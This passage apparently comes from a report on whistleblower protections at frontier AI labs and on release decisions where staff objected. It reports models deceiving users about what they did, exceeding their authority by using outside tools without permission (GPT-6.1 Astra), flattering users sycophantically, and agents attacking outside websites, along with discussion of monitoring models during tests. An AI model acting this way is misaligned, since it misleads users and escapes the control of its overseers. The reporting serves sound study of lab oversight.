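The flaw Dana found doesn't meet the definition because it lets a person use the model to write malware, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition excludes attacks directed by a human, however large. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. Staff who test for biological weapons or loss of control therefore have better protection than colleagues who test for criminal hacking.

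### The anonymous channel and the board

An employee who doesn't trust her manager can use a reporting channel. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law's frontier AI rules. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires companies to tell covered employees about these rights.

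The required updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report altogether, but they are too slow for a dispute about a launch. If an OpenAI employee had used the channel on the day the company declared Astra Critical, her first update might have come weeks after the launch, and the directors might not have seen her report for three months. She could write to the directors herself. The law allows her to tell a person with authority over her, which might include a director, although the statute doesn't mention directors in that passage. A lab could easily remove the doubt by naming a director staff may write to.

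Anonymity can also fail. If only four people tested a safeguard, a detailed report about it will point to one of them. An employee who is identified may not be protected, because the law sets two standards. She needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported suspicion may therefore use the channel and have no claim if her manager identifies and punishes her. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that the law professor Lawrence Lessig thinks a good-faith standard throughout would be simpler for employees. Good faith would also suit safety testing better, since much of a tester's work is following up suspicions that turn out to be wrong.

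### Going to a regulator

A covered employee can take the same concern to California's Attorney General or a federal authority without first raising it at work, but it is less certain that anyone will act on it. The Institute for Law & AI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General's office must also be able to judge whether a claim about a model is true. It has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

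If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule helps employees because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, since few dangers to children from a chatbot would meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

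The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a court can award damages and legal fees. The court can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so.

SB 53 does not protect outside organisations that evaluate models, and it protects contractors only if they can persuade a court that they are really employees. Both are serious omissions, because labs often rely on contractors to test models and have begun to invite evaluators inside. Someone at an evaluation firm may see the same flaw as Dana and have more reason to keep quiet, since the lab can choose another firm next time.

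From January 2027, the Attorney General must report anonymised totals of disclosures by covered employees each year. These figures will be the first official measure of how much staff use the law. A low total would be as ambiguous as a low number of filings at the nuclear regulator.

### Europe and Congress

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. To be protected, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She may report inside the company or directly to the authorities, including through a secure channel run by the European Commission's AI Office. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

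The directive protects reports of breaches, so on paper it has the same gap as ordinary American law. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against staff who report such risks to the authorities. But most frontier labs employ most of their safety staff in the United States. Although these employees could report to EU authorities, they might struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

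Congress has not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers. The leading proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring them to identify a broken law. Dana's malware finding would be much more likely to qualify than under SB 53, because the bill sets no minimum of 50 deaths. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

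The bill has supporters in both parties but has made little progress. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. As of 26 November, the House version had not reached a committee markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

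Another federal bill could weaken California's protections without mentioning whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If it overrode the duties in SB 53, Californian employees would have fewer violations to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep more protective laws, but she had not yet published the new wording.

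### OpenAI's exit agreements

California's protections don't cover talking to a journalist or posting online. An employee who speaks publicly can usually expect to lose her job. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing most of what they had earned there.

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, the latter being a promise not to criticise the company. The non-disparagement terms had no end date, and even admitting that they existed was a breach, as Willison (2024) quotes Piper. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars. The company also gave people little time to decide.

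The secrecy made the arrangement unusually effective. Someone deciding whether to sign couldn't find out what others had done. Outsiders had no reason to think former staff were under any restriction, so they could easily have assumed that those who said nothing were content.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He was risking nearly $2 million, 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, though he still had to keep its confidential information secret. After he spoke about it, Piper could report on terms that nobody before him had been free to discuss.

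Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records him saying that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. The first point is a weak defence, because a threat can work without being carried out. His claim of ignorance became harder to believe when Piper reported, in a second article, that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad powers over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for them.

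Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and began releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms that bound them but not the company. *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether every former employee had received the message, since anyone still under the agreement could not say so. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by publishing a general release that anyone could cite.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's staff agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact it. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to examine every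 such agreement and to fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI responded that its policy protected staff who made lawful disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit documents.

This complaint is the best-known case of frontier lab staff going to a regulator, and it concerned contracts rather than a dangerous model. The whistleblowers could rely on the SEC's existing rule against obstruction, but someone worried about a model's abilities had no comparable rule to cite. Grassley's office had a copy of the complaint, and when he introduced his bill the following May, he cited restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for it.

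### The four principles of Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, and they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

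1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding money that people have earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns about risk publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
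4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee may mistake an unfavorable decision for a failure of the other procedures, and she may reveal details that help an attacker. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and said the principle would apply only until an adequate anonymous procedure existed. They had a point, because if employees had no final option, a company could run a slow and useless procedure at no risk to itself.

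Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI had dropped its threat to equity before the letter appeared. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's former staff had also signed non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic later wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that such clauses must not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

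Labs have adopted the second principle only in part. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and affirms that staff may report to government agencies. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and required a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Neither policy gives employees a right to take confidential material to an independent organisation of their choice. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can't check an unpublished policy and job applicants can't read it before joining, though it may still protect staff.

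### Acting together

Staff who act as a group are harder to punish than one person and can achieve things that no reporting channel offers. The clearest example is the letter that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI. The board dismissed him as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed.

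The employees got most of what they asked for in less than a week. Altman and Brockman returned, and three of the four directors left the board. The letter succeeded because the staff could have taken most of the company's value with them, and Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving.

The signatories were objecting to a decision of the board, the body to which a safety researcher would appeal against the chief executive, so their success was not a victory for safety staff. They showed future directors that they could lose their seats for overruling a popular chief executive. Dana could not expect 700 colleagues to threaten to resign over a flaw in a filter. The 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter had much less bargaining power, and they asked for commitments that companies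 could adopt slowly or ignore.

US labour law also protects many employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a letter about a model's danger to the public. Safety staff who organise such a letter therefore rely for protection mainly on their numbers and on being hard to replace.

By August 2026, all the frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July, according to Axios. Axios called "pacing" a milder term than the alternatives and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The letter gave staff a public statement to quote to their employers, but its effect on any particular model is hard to establish. OpenAI did not credit the letter for its August pause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023, described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.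 Dana's executive could accept that definition and still say four days was enough.

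## Release decisions in which staff objected, and what happened

Outsiders can judge whether a lab keeps its written promises to safety staff by looking at what executives did when a launch was close and someone inside the company was worried. There is enough evidence to examine several decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between late 2022 and November 2026. Most were OpenAI's, partly because its current and former staff have often talked to journalists, so the number of cases doesn't show that OpenAI treats objectors worse than other labs do.

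The evidence varies in quality. Readers can usually believe a company's written admission of a mistake, though it may leave out who made it. A named former employee has a reputation to lose but may have seen only part of what happened. Anonymous staff can be accurate, but readers can't judge their motives or how close they were to the decision.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft ran a test in India of a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the DSB's approval. He also said that the DSB learned of the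 test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

Kokotajlo had heard this from others. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but after the article appeared it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand. The claim that the DSB did nothing afterwards still depends on Kokotajlo's account.

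OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test at the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also writes that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the DSB. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he did not confirm this.

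The employee in the hallway spoke too late to affect the test in India. But the directors began to doubt what Altman told them, and Toner later said that inaccurate information about safety processes was one of the reasons the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI disputes that safety was the cause. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, said an outside review had concluded that the directors did not act over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be accurate, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports a safety review even if they don't think any product is dangerous.

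The DSB's weakness was that a company could launch a model without submitting it for review. A reviewer with a veto can block only the models it receives. A lab can reduce this risk by making the review a technical requirement for launch, for instance by having the safety office hold the credentials engineers need to connect a new model to customers.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early trial of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had first published five months before. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One of the Post's anonymous sources said "we basically failed" at the process.

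A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the Post also left unnamed, said the tests took one week, which was enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do the work and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Both sides therefore agree that the testing was hurried but disagree about whether it was good enough. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that an analysis after the launch had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In its assessment published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, a level at which the framework allowed release.

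Nobody has produced a written objection from before GPT-4o's launch, so it is unclear what staff told executives or whether anyone formally asked for more time. The complaint is about process, so it could be justified even though the model caused none of the catastrophes the framework was meant to prevent.

### Shorter tests in 2025

By the following spring, some of OpenAI's testers thought hurried reviews had become normal. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025.

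OpenAI had committed to testing what its models could do if an attacker retrained them for a harmful purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke under his own name, argued that the company had done this only in a limited way and with older models. Other critics objected that the company tested early versions of its models and released later ones.

Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, replied that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the early versions were basically the same as the final ones. The efficiency claim could be true for tests that a computer can run and score, but it is less convincing for the search for unexpected behaviour, because testers need time to form a suspicion and follow it up.

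METR, an outside evaluator, confirmed part of the complaint. On the day of o3's release, it wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance. The reports show how a company can reduce its testers' influence without rejecting their advice, by leaving them too little time to find anything worth reporting, but they don't establish that a tester told executives to wait and was overruled.

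### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself described the best-documented case of executives overriding testers. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reviews an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

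During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often approve of agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse for some users.

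Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced model designers talked with the model at length, in what staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety staff ran tests that could block a launch, mostly of the harm a malicious user could do.
- A small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

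OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the designers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody in the hands-on tests explicitly named sycophancy, and no test before launch measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

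OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, citing users' positive reactions, but does not say who made the decision or whether those experts were involved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. On 2 May, OpenAI published its review and called the launch the wrong decision.

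Other employees gave slightly different explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the model designer Aidan McLaughlin blamed a system message with unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. These explanations are compatible with the review, and they suggest that the company was still working out in public what had gone wrong.

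The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest failure was letting its automated tests and user trials overrule the people who had used the model. One reason to agree with him is that OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial relied partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in that trial because of that flaw. Apart from fixed tests and feedback from pleased users, the only evidence was the designers' impressions.

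The warning is easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say how often designers had felt that something was off before an update that turned out fine. If they had felt that way every time, their vague worry about this update was weak evidence, and launching was a reasonable mistake. If they rarely had, executives should have asked what was bothering them before launching. Written predictions from testers before each launch would show which was true.

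### New launch rules after the rollback

OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates. It would:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, using both measurements and testers' impressions;
- treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch;
- block launches on the strength of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good;
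- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early and comment on it;
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

The third commitment matters most for staff. Before April 2025, a designer's bad feeling about a model had to outweigh good metrics to stop a launch, but under the new rule it can be enough even when the metrics are good. OpenAI did not say which employees could invoke the rule, how many of them had to agree, or whether anyone had to answer them in writing, and an executive could still consider their concerns and launch anyway.

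The designers were thus able to voice their unease about this update, but they did not influence its release. Users' reactions after launch changed the result. The designers' unease did affect the rules for later models, but only because the update went wrong in public within three days. If the harm had appeared slowly, among a few isolated users, the update might have stayed in place for months because of its favourable numbers.

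### Emails about monitoring in 2026

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation from September, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said no new security measures followed.

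The Times saw the emails, so the warning and the reply are better established than most anonymous claims. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the two employees, who were not authorised to speak. Other staff told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

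OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster, but did not explain why executives had put the schedule first.

The executives read and answered the employees' warning, so it wasn't quite ignored, but it didn't change their decision. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, because a monitor has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour in time for someone to act. Still, it would have given the company a chance to notice sooner, and the executives refused it, citing a release date. A memo stating which risk they were accepting would have let the board compare that risk with what happened in July.

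### The dispute over adult content

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would let age-verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The American Bazaar reports that he and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, were the executives publicly responsible for the plan. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, opposed the adult mode and had raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Most of what outsiders know about her objections comes from a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources.

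Members of a council that advised OpenAI on well-being had also asked it to reconsider, according to TechSpot. In March 2026, the Journal reported that the company's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With tens of millions of young users, that error rate would have let large numbers of minors into the adult mode, so the objectors had measurable as well as moral grounds for concern.

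OpenAI fired Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, accusing her of sexual discrimination. She had been on leave beforehand, Landymore writes in Futurism, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that the firing was linked to her objections.

Whether she discriminated against a colleague is a separate question from whether her objection led to her dismissal. Managers could have dismissed her because they believed a false complaint, regardless of her objection to adult content, or they could have used a true complaint as a pretext to remove a critic. The public evidence is limited to the company's statement, her denial and the timing, which settle neither question. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in October 2026, when it said it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising concerns, according to Financial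 Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The feature did not appear on schedule. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors expressed concern about the effects of sexual content. The company was also cutting back on side projects to concentrate on its main products. Beiermeister, who had opposed the feature, had lost her job two months earlier.

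It is hard to say how much she contributed to stopping the launch. Her objection may have encouraged colleagues to speak, or worried investors once the Journal reported it, but the faulty age estimates might have stopped the launch without her. Other employees may be more likely to remember that a vice president objected and was gone within weeks. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, staff who don't believe it may keep their own doubts to themselves.

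### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, named two failings in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Zvi quotes at length. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority, acting without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

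CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Jain, OpenAI wants its models to keep working when a task becomes difficult, and Astra did this better than earlier models, but such persistence can lead a model to exceed the limits a user has set.

Journalists described a more active role for the researchers. The Journal wrote that they had raised safety concerns during internal testing, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also attributed the delay to concerns researchers had raised. Neither identified the researchers or described a disagreement with executives. Someone may have had to argue hard for the delay, or the results may have been bad enough that everyone agreed quickly.

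Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, and that the company was not shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. His description fits the facts, though he may also have wanted to reassure investors and customers. Companies often cancel products that fail their tests, and an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product even for a customer with no interest in AI safety.

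OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions. But skipping a model that week did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because Anthropic had launched a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, six days before the announcement, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the company has used that event to present new products.

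Any of several pressures on OpenAI could have made executives more willing to listen. The company had disclosed a few days earlier that its agents had accessed the websites of US government agencies, and its president was due at the White House the next day. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. Hundreds of OpenAI's own employees had also signed the July letter calling for slower development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026).

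The decision resembles what OpenAI promised after the sycophancy episode, when it said that deception could block a launch. But it is only a partial test of that promise, because the measurements were bad in September 2026, whereas in April 2025 they were good and the testers were uneasy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows of a launch that the company has stopped because of testers' impressions alone.

On the same day, OpenAI set out how it hopes to approve future training runs. According to Zvi's summary, the process includes written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If such records existed for GPT-6.1 Astra, an auditor could tell whether a researcher's argument or a failed test led to the decision.

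### Claude Mythos Preview

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to the advocacy group ARI, Anthropic reported that the model had found, and in some cases exploited, flaws in major software that were unknown to its developers, including some that were decades old. In June, the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, according to Zvi's *AI #172*.

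The reasoning comes from Anthropic itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back for four months after training it in February, because its protections against misuse for hacking were not ready. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who had accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence like everyone else. Amodei therefore had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

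Some of those months would have passed anyway, because a lab needs time to test a model after training it. Mythos was also very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before a general release. A restricted launch let the company charge a few large customers while it worked on reducing the cost. Safety could still have been a reason for the restriction, since Anthropic could have sold the model at a high price to anyone willing to pay.

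Public alarm is a weaker explanation for the restriction. Senior financial officials in Washington called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model, but they met after Anthropic had announced the restriction. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to limit access, so someone at the company made a judgement that went beyond the written policy.

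Safety staff produced the findings behind that judgement. According to the system card, they also had input earlier, through a 24-hour review of an early version's alignment before most employees could use it. But Anthropic has not described anyone objecting to a general release, or any executive who wanted one. The case shows that a lab will sometimes act on its testers' results even when this puts it at some disadvantage, though it is unknown whether staff had to persuade anyone.

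### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, which he said he would extend if safety work had not progressed enough by then. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covered some frontier models and would last until the company got better at detecting and preventing misuse.

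During that time, Anthropic was moving well over 100 employees from building and running models to security, alignment and monitoring. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. These changes divert staff from model development and delay research, but they give safety staff more colleagues and more time, which they may need more than another right to object.

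Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, which would rule out a failed test, and he mentioned no objection from staff. The outside influences are easier to identify. He wanted Congress to pass rules on the pace of AI development and presented Anthropic's measures as a first step towards them. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had drawn public support from colleagues who stayed. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

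The financial incentives are ambiguous. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. The shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to other news. A lab that has just raised $81 billion can also afford a six-week delay more easily than one that needs revenue from its next model.

### How much to credit to staff

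When a company cites test results as its reason for holding a model back, staff may still deserve much of the credit for the decision. They built a new hacking test for GPT-6 Astra, and someone also had to think of testing whether GPT-6.1 Astra would stay within its instructions.

Executives went ahead when the warning was an impression or a complaint about time, as with both versions of GPT-4o, and when it concerned possible future problems, as with the monitoring emails. They waited when staff had measured a serious fault in the model itself. This may be because executives respond to strong evidence. But they also had commercial reasons to delay the models they held back, because GPT-6.1 Astra was unreliable and Mythos was expensive to run. Staff may instead prevail mainly when the business loses little by agreeing with them.

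Separating the two explanations would require a case in which tests clearly showed a danger, the product was otherwise ready and profitable, and competitors were close behind. Mythos is the closest example, and it somewhat favours the first explanation, since other companies were only months behind. But Anthropic chose to publicise that case. A lab has little reason to publicise a launch that went ahead despite an equally clear warning, so outsiders usually hear of one only when an employee talks or something goes wrong.

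The public may never learn of a successful objection if the lab fixes the problem before announcing a launch date. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often labs overrule staff, but they may also miss objections that executives rejected without visible harm.

New hires at one lab can also influence the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new employees to tell those companies which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that the companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and the account helps a company that wants to look responsible. If he is right, some restraint at the labs comes from people who never filed an objection there, so records of dissent would not show it.

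| Decision | Who decided | Did they hear staff or reviewers first? | Did staff change the result? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | No, it skipped the DSB | No | A named former employee, at second hand; Microsoft later confirmed the skipped review |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | They had test results after one week; no written objection is public | No sign of it | Anonymous staff and a company spokeswoman |
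| o3 launch, April 2025 | OpenAI's leaders | Unclear | No sign of it | Anonymous testers, one named former employee, and METR's statement |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, which names nobody | Yes, some testers were uneasy | Not the launch; OpenAI changed its rules after the rollback | OpenAI's own review |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | OpenAI executives | Yes, by email | No, according to the employees | Emails that the New York Times saw, and anonymous employees |
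| Adult content, 2025–26 | OpenAI's leaders | Yes, according to press reports | Possibly; OpenAI shelved the feature after dismissing Beiermeister | Anonymous sources; statements from both sides about the dismissal |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, which names nobody | Yes | Probably, through test results | Saachi Jain's statements and press reports |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, which names nobody | It had their test results; no objection is public | Probably, through test results | Anthropic's system card and Amodei's later account |
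| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Unclear | Unclear | Amodei's essay |

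## What departing researchers said, sorted by reason

A lab's account of a launch seldom includes what its safety researchers thought of the decision afterwards. Researchers who resign can speak more freely, at least since OpenAI dropped the exit terms that forbade criticism, and many have published their reasons for leaving. Those reasons differ a good deal, though news reports tend to present them as one repeated warning.

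### Two questions to ask of each statement

Suppose Dana resigns after the launch she warned against. Two questions help to establish what she objects to:

- Would she have stayed if the company had reached the same decision by a procedure she thought fair?
- Would she have stayed if the same procedure had produced a different decision?

| Fair procedure, same decision | Same procedure, different decision | Likely reason |
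|---|---|---|
| She stays | She leaves | Process complaint |
| She leaves | She stays | Outcome disagreement |
| She stays | She stays | Both, and either change would have been enough |
| She leaves | She leaves | Something wider than one decision, such as a strategy disagreement |

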